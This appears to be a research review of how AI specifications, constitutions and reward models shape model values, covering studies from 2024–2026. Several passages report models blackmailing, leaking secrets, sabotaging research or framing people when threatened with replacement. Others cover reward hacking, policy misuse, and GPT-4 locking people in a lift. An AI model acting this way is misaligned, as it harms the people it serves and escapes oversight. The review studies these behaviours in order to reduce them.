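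This is a reasonable way to find scenarios worth checking, but a scenario that leads to five violations may simply be hard. The researchers' evidence that the specification is at fault comes from reading examples, and the ones they present show real tensions. The percentages also don't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to produce conflicts.

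In 17.9% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, every answer complied with the specification. In one such scenario, a user living in a dangerous area asks how to build a weapon for self-defense. All the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The specification gave the judges no grounds for preferring the more helpful refusals. This omission may have been deliberate or an oversight.

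The judges often disagreed with each other too. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the chatbot provided one. OpenAI's o3 found the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet found that leaving out two well-established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy. The word "accuracy" doesn't settle whether omissions count, and the same question arises when specifying honesty.

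### How often principles leave the choice open

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied data that developers use to train reward models. For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o which answer 21 principles favored, one principle at a time. The principles came from an earlier project in which members of the public helped write a constitution for a chatbot. A pair of answers then falls into one of three groups:

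- consensus, if at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other
- conflict, if two principles favor different answers
- indifference, if no principle favors either answer

Principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of the answer pairs in two widely used datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. In those pairs, and in pairs where no principle favoured either answer, the list of principles did not determine which answer was better, so raters had to use their own judgement.

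Adding principles to cover more cases tends to create more conflicts. A list of 21 principles contains 210 pairs that could conflict, and a list of 56 contains 1,540. Narrowing a principle avoids some conflicts, but then it applies to fewer cases.

An obvious remedy is to rank the principles. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do this by requiring a robot to obey orders unless doing so would let a human come to harm. In an experiment by He et al., GPT-4 was told that it was operating a lift under Asimov's laws. In the scenario, it had heard that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them and released them only after some time. The laws ranked preventing harm above obeying orders, but GPT-4 still had to decide what counted as harm.

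A strict ranking would also fail to reproduce the raters' choices. In Anthropic's data, no principle won every conflict it was in. Buyl and colleagues therefore gave each principle c a weight w, and estimated the chance that raters side with one principle over another as

σ(w_c − w_c′)

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with principles in place of answers. If the weight on "avoid harm" is 1 higher than the weight on "be helpful", raters side with "avoid harm" in about 73% of the cases where the two conflict. Raters had applied such weights without anyone writing them down.

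Reward models trained on the raters' choices recovered much of this ordering. In the Anthropic data, a reward model built on Llama ranked 14.3% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the raters, and one built on Mistral reversed 20.5%. A random ordering would reverse 50% on average. The chatbots trained with those reward models reversed 71.2% and 43.9% of pairs, respectively, slightly more than before the training.

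These figures suggest that a chatbot may not adopt the priorities its reward model has learned. But Buyl and colleagues asked the chatbots which of two answers was better, and did not examine answers the chatbots wrote. The Llama chatbot also contradicted the principles in about two-thirds of consensus cases, so it may just have been bad at judging answers.

Human raters went against the consensus too, in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh because neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, and the raters had not been asked to apply these 21. A rater who preferred an answer for its tact would count as arbitrary if tact was not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged how some of the principles applied. Its own choices contradicted the consensus less than 1% of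 the time, but it had supplied the verdicts that made up the consensus. The 28.9% probably includes both carelessness and judgement that the list did not capture.

### Recovering principles from choices

We can measure that uncaptured judgement more directly by starting with people's choices, summarizing them as principles, and checking how many choices the principles recover. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

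agreement(original choices, choices of a model that follows c)

Their method works as follows:

1. A language model looks at each pair of answers and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the data.
4. The method discards principles that rarely apply or that predict the choices badly, and keeps the best n.

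When the researchers generated artificial data from three simple rules, such as a preference for cats over dogs, the method often found principles that closely matched those rules.

Human choices were harder to test. Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice of four people on each of 648 comparisons. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these choices without a constitution, and adding one did not improve its agreement. The constitution might still have contained useful information that this test couldn't detect.

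They therefore reversed every choice, so that the worse answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one derived from 65 other comparisons. When they used half of the data to derive the constitution and the other half to test it, the figures were 34% and 61%. Guessing would give 50%. A short list of principles changed the model's verdicts a great deal, but the model still disagreed with about two in five choices. Some of these mismatches reflect disagreement among the four people, and some may reflect GPT-4o's reluctance to prefer bad answers, so not all of them are judgements that nobody could put into words.

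How much a constitution recovers also depends on the model that uses it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when it used the constitutions GPT-4o had written for the reversed choices. A description that works with one model may therefore fail with another.

The recovered principles can reveal preferences that nobody meant to express. In two datasets, the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to about 97% of pairs and predicted 57% to 58% of the choices correctly. A reward model trained on those choices could learn this principle, though no developer would write it into a specification. Stating the preference in words makes such a proxy feature easier to notice and remove.

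But a principle that predicts people's choices may not be their reason for making them. Quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, so the choices still don't determine which values lie behind them. The researchers ran the method six times on the unreversed comparisons, and only three of the resulting constitutions included principles favoring wordy or repetitive answers. Because the method can miss a bias, a constitution with no biased principles doesn't show that the data are unbiased.

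### When vagueness is useful

Disagreement counts as a flaw in all these measurements, but vague language can also be useful. Legislators who disagree about details can still pass a law if its wording allows several readings, and a broad standard can cover situations nobody foresaw. Vagueness can also make people think. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who points to evidence that drivers may slow down and have fewer accidents on streets with fewer markings and signals, because they have to pay attention to other people.

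In the same paper, Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of ambiguity collapse, which happens when a language model gives one meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones and so bypasses the people who would otherwise have debated it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. People and institutions often settle disputed words too, but one model can do so for millions of users, who may take its answer as final and usually have no way to appeal it.

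Some losses are practical. A user may never learn that another reading existed, or may act on the model's values while believing they are neutral. Other losses build up over time, as people get less practice weighing hard cases and different models settle on the same reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes losses like these.

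A serious objection to using entropy as a target is that it can hide moral disagreement. Suppose 12 interpreters split 7–5 on whether a joke is hateful under a rule, and all 12 agree after the rule is rewritten. Entropy falls from 0.98 to 0 whether the rewrite clarified what the author meant or settled a real moral disagreement in favor of one side. A developer could instead keep the 7–5 split on record and ask people to decide, or have the chatbot tell the user that opinions differ.

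In practice, however, a judge model's habits settle how a vague principle in a specification is read, because the model has to give a verdict each time it applies the principle. In the study by He and colleagues, all five judge models tended towards broad readings when they weren't told how to read the rules, but the strength of this tendency varied by model and by rule. Vague laws work as well as they do partly because courts, agencies and legislatures can correct a bad reading.

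### Decided cases

Caputo argues that designers should learn from how courts combine rules with cases. A judge starts with the rule and then looks at earlier decisions that applied it to particular facts. Over time, these decisions make the rule's meaning more specific. If a court allows the memorial truck because nobody drives it, and later bans an electric scooter because it endangers walkers, the next judge knows much more about the rule than she could learn from its text. Researchers have begun to build similar collections of decided cases for AI systems. These could help with judgements that people can't state in general terms, since the doctor who can't define evasiveness can still mark 50 answers as evasive.

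But a set of precedents, like any other set of examples, may fit several rules equally well. Caputo accepts this, and accepts that a judge must then choose between the rules by appealing to values such as justice. The truck and scooter decisions fit both "no moving vehicles" and "no vehicles that endanger walkers", but a slow milk float with a careful driver breaks only the first rule.

Courts reduce this problem by publishing their reasons. If the judge wrote that the scooter was dangerous, the next judge has grounds for letting in the milk float. The comparisons that train most reward models lack such reasons. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a label marking one answer as better doesn't show which principle took priority, or whether the raters' instructions or a tie-breaking rule settled the matter. He draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study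 of interpretation, to argue that working out how a principle applies to a case is part of working out what it requires. He therefore recommends that developers record why one principle overrode another, so that others can review the decision.

He also objects to testing a chatbot only on fixed pairs of answers. A chatbot might respond to an unclear request by asking what the user means, but a test that offers two complete answers can't show whether it would. If each answer counts as either a success or a failure, the failure rate measured on the test's answers can be off by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of those answers and that of the chatbot's own. With a distance of 0.3, a chatbot that seems to fail 5% of the time could fail up to 35% of the time in use.

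The analogy with courts has limits. Buyl and colleagues note that judges make relatively few decisions, and that higher courts can correct them before a mistake spreads. Raters make huge numbers of small choices that hardly anyone reviews, and a deployed model can repeat the result in millions of conversations. Developers could not publish a reasoned opinion for every comparison, but they could for the cases where their judge models disagree most.

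## Do examples, descriptions or both together carry over better?

Developers can teach a model a written specification along with examples of the conduct it describes, which gives the model both decisions and the reasons for them. In 2026 several teams compared such combinations with simpler training, and tested the models in situations that the examples didn't cover.

### One set of examples, two values

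Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, started with examples that fit more than one value. In their training chats, an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. It might favor affordable things, favor things associated with American culture, or just like those cheeses, and more chats of the same kind could not show which explanation is right.

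Li and colleagues used text to settle which value the cheese preferences reflected. Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pretraining on ordinary text and fine-tuning on examples, in which the model trains on machine-written documents that discuss its specification. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a preference for American things. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

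The two models learned different values. The first preferred cheaper items in areas that never came up in the cheese chats, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents without the chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats also contributed.

A made-up calculation with Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of training can work together. Suppose training on the documents about affordability gives the model the probabilities in the middle column.

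| Explanation of the assistant's conduct | After the documents | After the cheese chats as well |
|---|---|---|
| It favors affordable things | 30% | 75% |
| It favors American things | 5% | 12.5% |
| It likes only these cheeses | 5% | 12.5% |
| It has no such preferences | 60% | 0% |

The chats rule out the last explanation but fit the other three equally well. The documents had already made affordability six times as likely as either of the other two. Without the documents, the first and third figures in the middle column might be swapped, and the same chats would then leave a 75% chance that the assistant likes only these cheeses. This calculation shows why a description can matter most when the examples are ambiguous, although a network doesn't perform it. ReCouPLe used reasons in a similar way to make a robot's reward model respond to size instead of color, though its reasons were attached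 to individual comparisons.

### From conversations to autonomous work

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, using a test that Lynch and colleagues designed in 2025. In the test, a model manages a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. The fine-tuning examples were much simpler than the test, with one question and one answer each. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

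The main comparison was with a version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its specification before it answers. The researchers based this baseline on the method's first stage, in which a model imitates examples of written reasoning and answers. The baseline therefore also uses a description, but the model sees it only through the reasoning in the examples. The table shows how often each model did something harmful.

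| Model | Starting rate | Examples with reasoning (baseline) | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, the combination removed 93% of the misconduct and the baseline removed 29%. On Qwen3-32B the figures were 87% and 74%, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the model. Documents followed by examples without written reasoning still beat the baseline on both models. But the baseline leaves out the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment, so these results don't show that midtraining beats the method as OpenAI uses it.

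The advantage also shrank as the number of examples grew. The researchers varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens (word fragments). With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a similar result, and Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples with reasoning. These fractions don't include the additional training on the documents.

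With enough reasoned examples, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct whether or not it had trained on the documents, so this test can't show which method is better. The documents may only substitute for more examples, or they may still help in harder situations. The researchers call for harder tests. The comparison also rests on a single training run at each size.

### Right actions, with and without reasons

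Anthropic studied the same kind of misconduct in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The team first tried training on situations similar to those in the test. Claude generated the dilemmas, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

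Next, they gave the model extra instructions for writing its answers, such as to think about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They then trained the new model on the answers without the instructions. These answers were more likely to discuss ethics and values instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

In a third kind of data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defenses act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why the operators and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the existing approval process. The table compares these kinds of data.

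| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test's | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data achieved the same result as a set 28 times larger that resembled the test much more closely. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test's, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, a problem the blackmail rate alone would not have revealed.

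These comparisons support giving reasons, but they don't isolate their effect. The best extra instructions also told the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the answers may have differed in attitude as well as in how much they explained. The plain transcripts also contained some reasoning. In one, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity.

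The quality of the reasoning in the advice data matters a lot. In the last step of producing this data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to match it better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, nearly as high as with no added training, even though the unrevised answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas and the prompt had asked for answers in line with the constitution. Much of the constitution's effect therefore came from improving the examples.

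### A preference model in unfamiliar territory

The team also tried choosing transcripts by their scores from the reward model used to train Claude, which Anthropic calls the preference model. This worked even worse than the filter behind the 15% result, a language model told to reject transcripts where the assistant misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poorly calibrated about good conduct in such situations. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

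This is a practical case of learned preferences failing to carry over from conversations to autonomous work, but it isn't a clean comparison of examples with descriptions. A preference model scores an answer as a whole, so a transcript could score well for clarity or thoroughness while handling the ethical problem badly. The other judge had instructions to look for only one thing. The post also gives no misconduct rate for the preference-model filter, so we can't tell how much worse it was.

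Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its training works, and the main figures cover only three kinds of situation. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that a score of zero on its tests doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if later training encouraged it.

### Explanations or more rules?

A specification that explains its rules might work better than one that only lists them, but a longer list of rules could also help by covering more cases. Li and colleagues tested both ideas with three specifications that shared five core rules. The first stated only those rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added many subrules to match the second's length. Each model trained on the same amount of data.

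Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced both misconduct and "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In the Qwen2.5 model, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the Qwen3 model, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations worked better than subrules in both models, but in Qwen3 the detail added by subrules was enough to produce most of the improvement.

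A partial retest found little benefit from giving reasons for rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included being honest and avoiding harm. The first gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from a preference for America, for example by arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

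The models learned these reasons well enough to repeat them. When the researchers asked why a model had made a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. In the agentic test after the initial training, the first two models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third about as often. But after further training that rewarded breaking the rules, no constitution did consistently better across the tests of misconduct, honesty and ability. The three models were also about equally likely to argue that a rule didn't apply.

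The retest used one model and trained it once on each constitution, so small differences could be due to chance. Its third constitution also gave a somewhat strange reason for being honest, and a model might well generalize better from an explanation of what lies do to the people who believe them. The two studies can both be right if the benefit of explanations depends on their quality, or if later training that rewards the opposite conduct removes that benefit. Neither study tested these possibilities directly.

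### Reciting a specification and acting on it

A model can learn to describe its values without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues worried about this when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than chats with the same information. The experimental models that remembered the constitution better also gave answers more in line with it and blackmailed less often. The team concluded that the models had not merely memorized the text.

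This correlation is encouraging, but training on more documents could improve recall and conduct separately. In the team's other results, reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving open-ended answers about values. The models also gave different answers depending on whether a question was about what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

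Jose and Stastny (2026) give a stronger warning in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find faults. Earlier work had found that when a model learns to reward hack, a training prompt expressing a similar idea can keep it from becoming more generally misaligned. After training on the documents, the model stated the new view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate.

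The model trained on the documents then learned to exploit faulty tests during reinforcement learning, and it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. So the model's answers about its beliefs wrongly predicted what it would learn from later training. Putting the documents' idea in the training prompt, however, did prevent the wider misalignment.

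In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to hack adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. This would explain why the cheese experiment worked so well, since Llama probably had no strong earlier associations with liking cream cheese. It would be harder to change what a model associates with honesty if it already links honesty to cautious wording, though nobody has tested this.

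The descriptions themselves are also a poor guide to what examples will teach. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how their conduct changed on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They repeated this for 49 training values, using both preference pairs and examples of good answers. Let a be a model's score on some value before training and a′ its score afterwards. The effect of the training is

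(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 1. The researchers tried to predict these effects from how similar the trained value was to the other one. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the similarity between the values' written descriptions, and 0.45 with the similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values. The highest correlation possible for any measure that treats the two values symmetrically was about 0.89.

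So a developer who trains a model on examples of honesty can't rely on similar wording in the specification to predict which other values will also change. But the study measured similarity of wording with an automatic tool, and a careful reader might predict the effects better. The study also doesn't show that models learn little from descriptions, because it trained its models only on examples and preferences.

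Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on six values at once, using 64 different sets of six. They inserted a reply that violated the target values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models returned more reliably when the six values had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similar descriptions had no clear effect.

### When documents are not enough

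The strongest negative result about documents comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). One copy of a model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well in difficult situations. Another copy trained on documents about systems choosing badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about maths and code, without any safety training.

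The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar stories. In more realistic chats, the model given documents about good conduct and the model given documents about bad conduct mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third model. In tests of autonomous work, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The documents about good conduct may have helped in the chats by making the model give more weight to safety, an effect the documents about bad conduct would also have had.

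Anthropic had more success with documents than OpenAI. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models were then trained on ordinary chats that taught no particular values. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's larger collections were similar in size. But OpenAI's documents described invented scenarios rather than the model's own specification, and its later training and tests were also different. It would help to check Anthropic's result with a further control in which a model reads documents of the same kind that recommend different conduct.

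In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a method that doesn't depend on midtraining. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training domains. So a model can also learn a value broadly by practicing it, if the practice is varied enough and the rewards are right.

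### Judges with written criteria

Descriptions can also specify what a reward model should score. A principle-following reward model takes a written principle P as input along with the prompt x and the answer y, so its score is r(P, x, y) instead of r(x, y). A developer can then switch from scoring accuracy to scoring brevity by changing P, without collecting new comparisons.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained Qwen3-8B to rank answers according to written principles. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained the model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. It ranked 81.9% of answer pairs correctly under the new principles, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training. A version trained and tested without any principles scored 67.4%.

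The last comparison exaggerates how much written principles improve the way a reward model represents a value. The test asks which answer better fits a particular principle, so a model that isn't given the principle lacks information it needs to rank the answers. The correct rankings also came from agreement among four language models, which people then checked. The researchers produced the training data the same way, but without the human check. High accuracy therefore shows that the model can apply new principles of a familiar kind much as other language models would.

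A test on an existing benchmark, RM-Bench, is more informative. In its hard pairs, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted. Yu and colleagues told every model to put factual accuracy above presentation and length. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by their model and by a Skywork reward model trained only on preferences.

| Test pairs | Skywork, preferences only | Qwen3-8B with the principle | RewardAnything with the principle |
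|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.3 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| Hard | 52.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 |
| Chat | 69.3 | 66.5 | 76.7 |
| Maths | 62.1 | 77.1 | 90.3 |
| Code | 53.4 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| Safety | 96.0 | 84.4 | 90.2 |

Skywork did almost as well as RewardAnything on the easy pairs but little better than chance on the hard ones. It seems to have relied on presentation as a proxy, even when instructed to ignore it. Yet Skywork did best of the three on safety, so learned preferences can work better than a general written principle on subjects the preference data cover well.

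These models differ in more than the principle. RewardAnything also writes out its reasoning before it scores, and without this step its accuracy on the 50 new principles fell from 81.9% to 73.9%. The training method mattered even more. When the model was trained to imitate correct judgements instead of learning by reinforcement, it scored 62.3%, worse than before any training, although it had the same principles and examples.

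Yu and colleagues then used the two reward models to train two versions of one chatbot on the same 2,000 prompts. RewardAnything scored answers by a single written principle about gently refusing harmful requests and rarely refusing harmless ones. The chatbot trained with RewardAnything wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the one trained with Skywork, and more of its refusals offered the user an alternative. This experiment directly compares the two kinds of reward model when used for training, but it covers only one chatbot and one kind of request.

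The choice of criteria also affects the results. In a preliminary experiment, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that principles a judge model wrote for itself barely improved its judgements, while a filtered set of principles improved them significantly. *C2* (2026) trained judges on misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way matched the accuracy of a judge that received rubrics from a model four times its size.

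Human labels would be a better test of whether judges apply a principle as people intend. *RLBFF* (2025) provides a small test set of 487 pairs of answers for which three people agreed on whether each answer met a stated criterion. One criterion is whether an answer contains incorrect information, which is close to one part of honesty.
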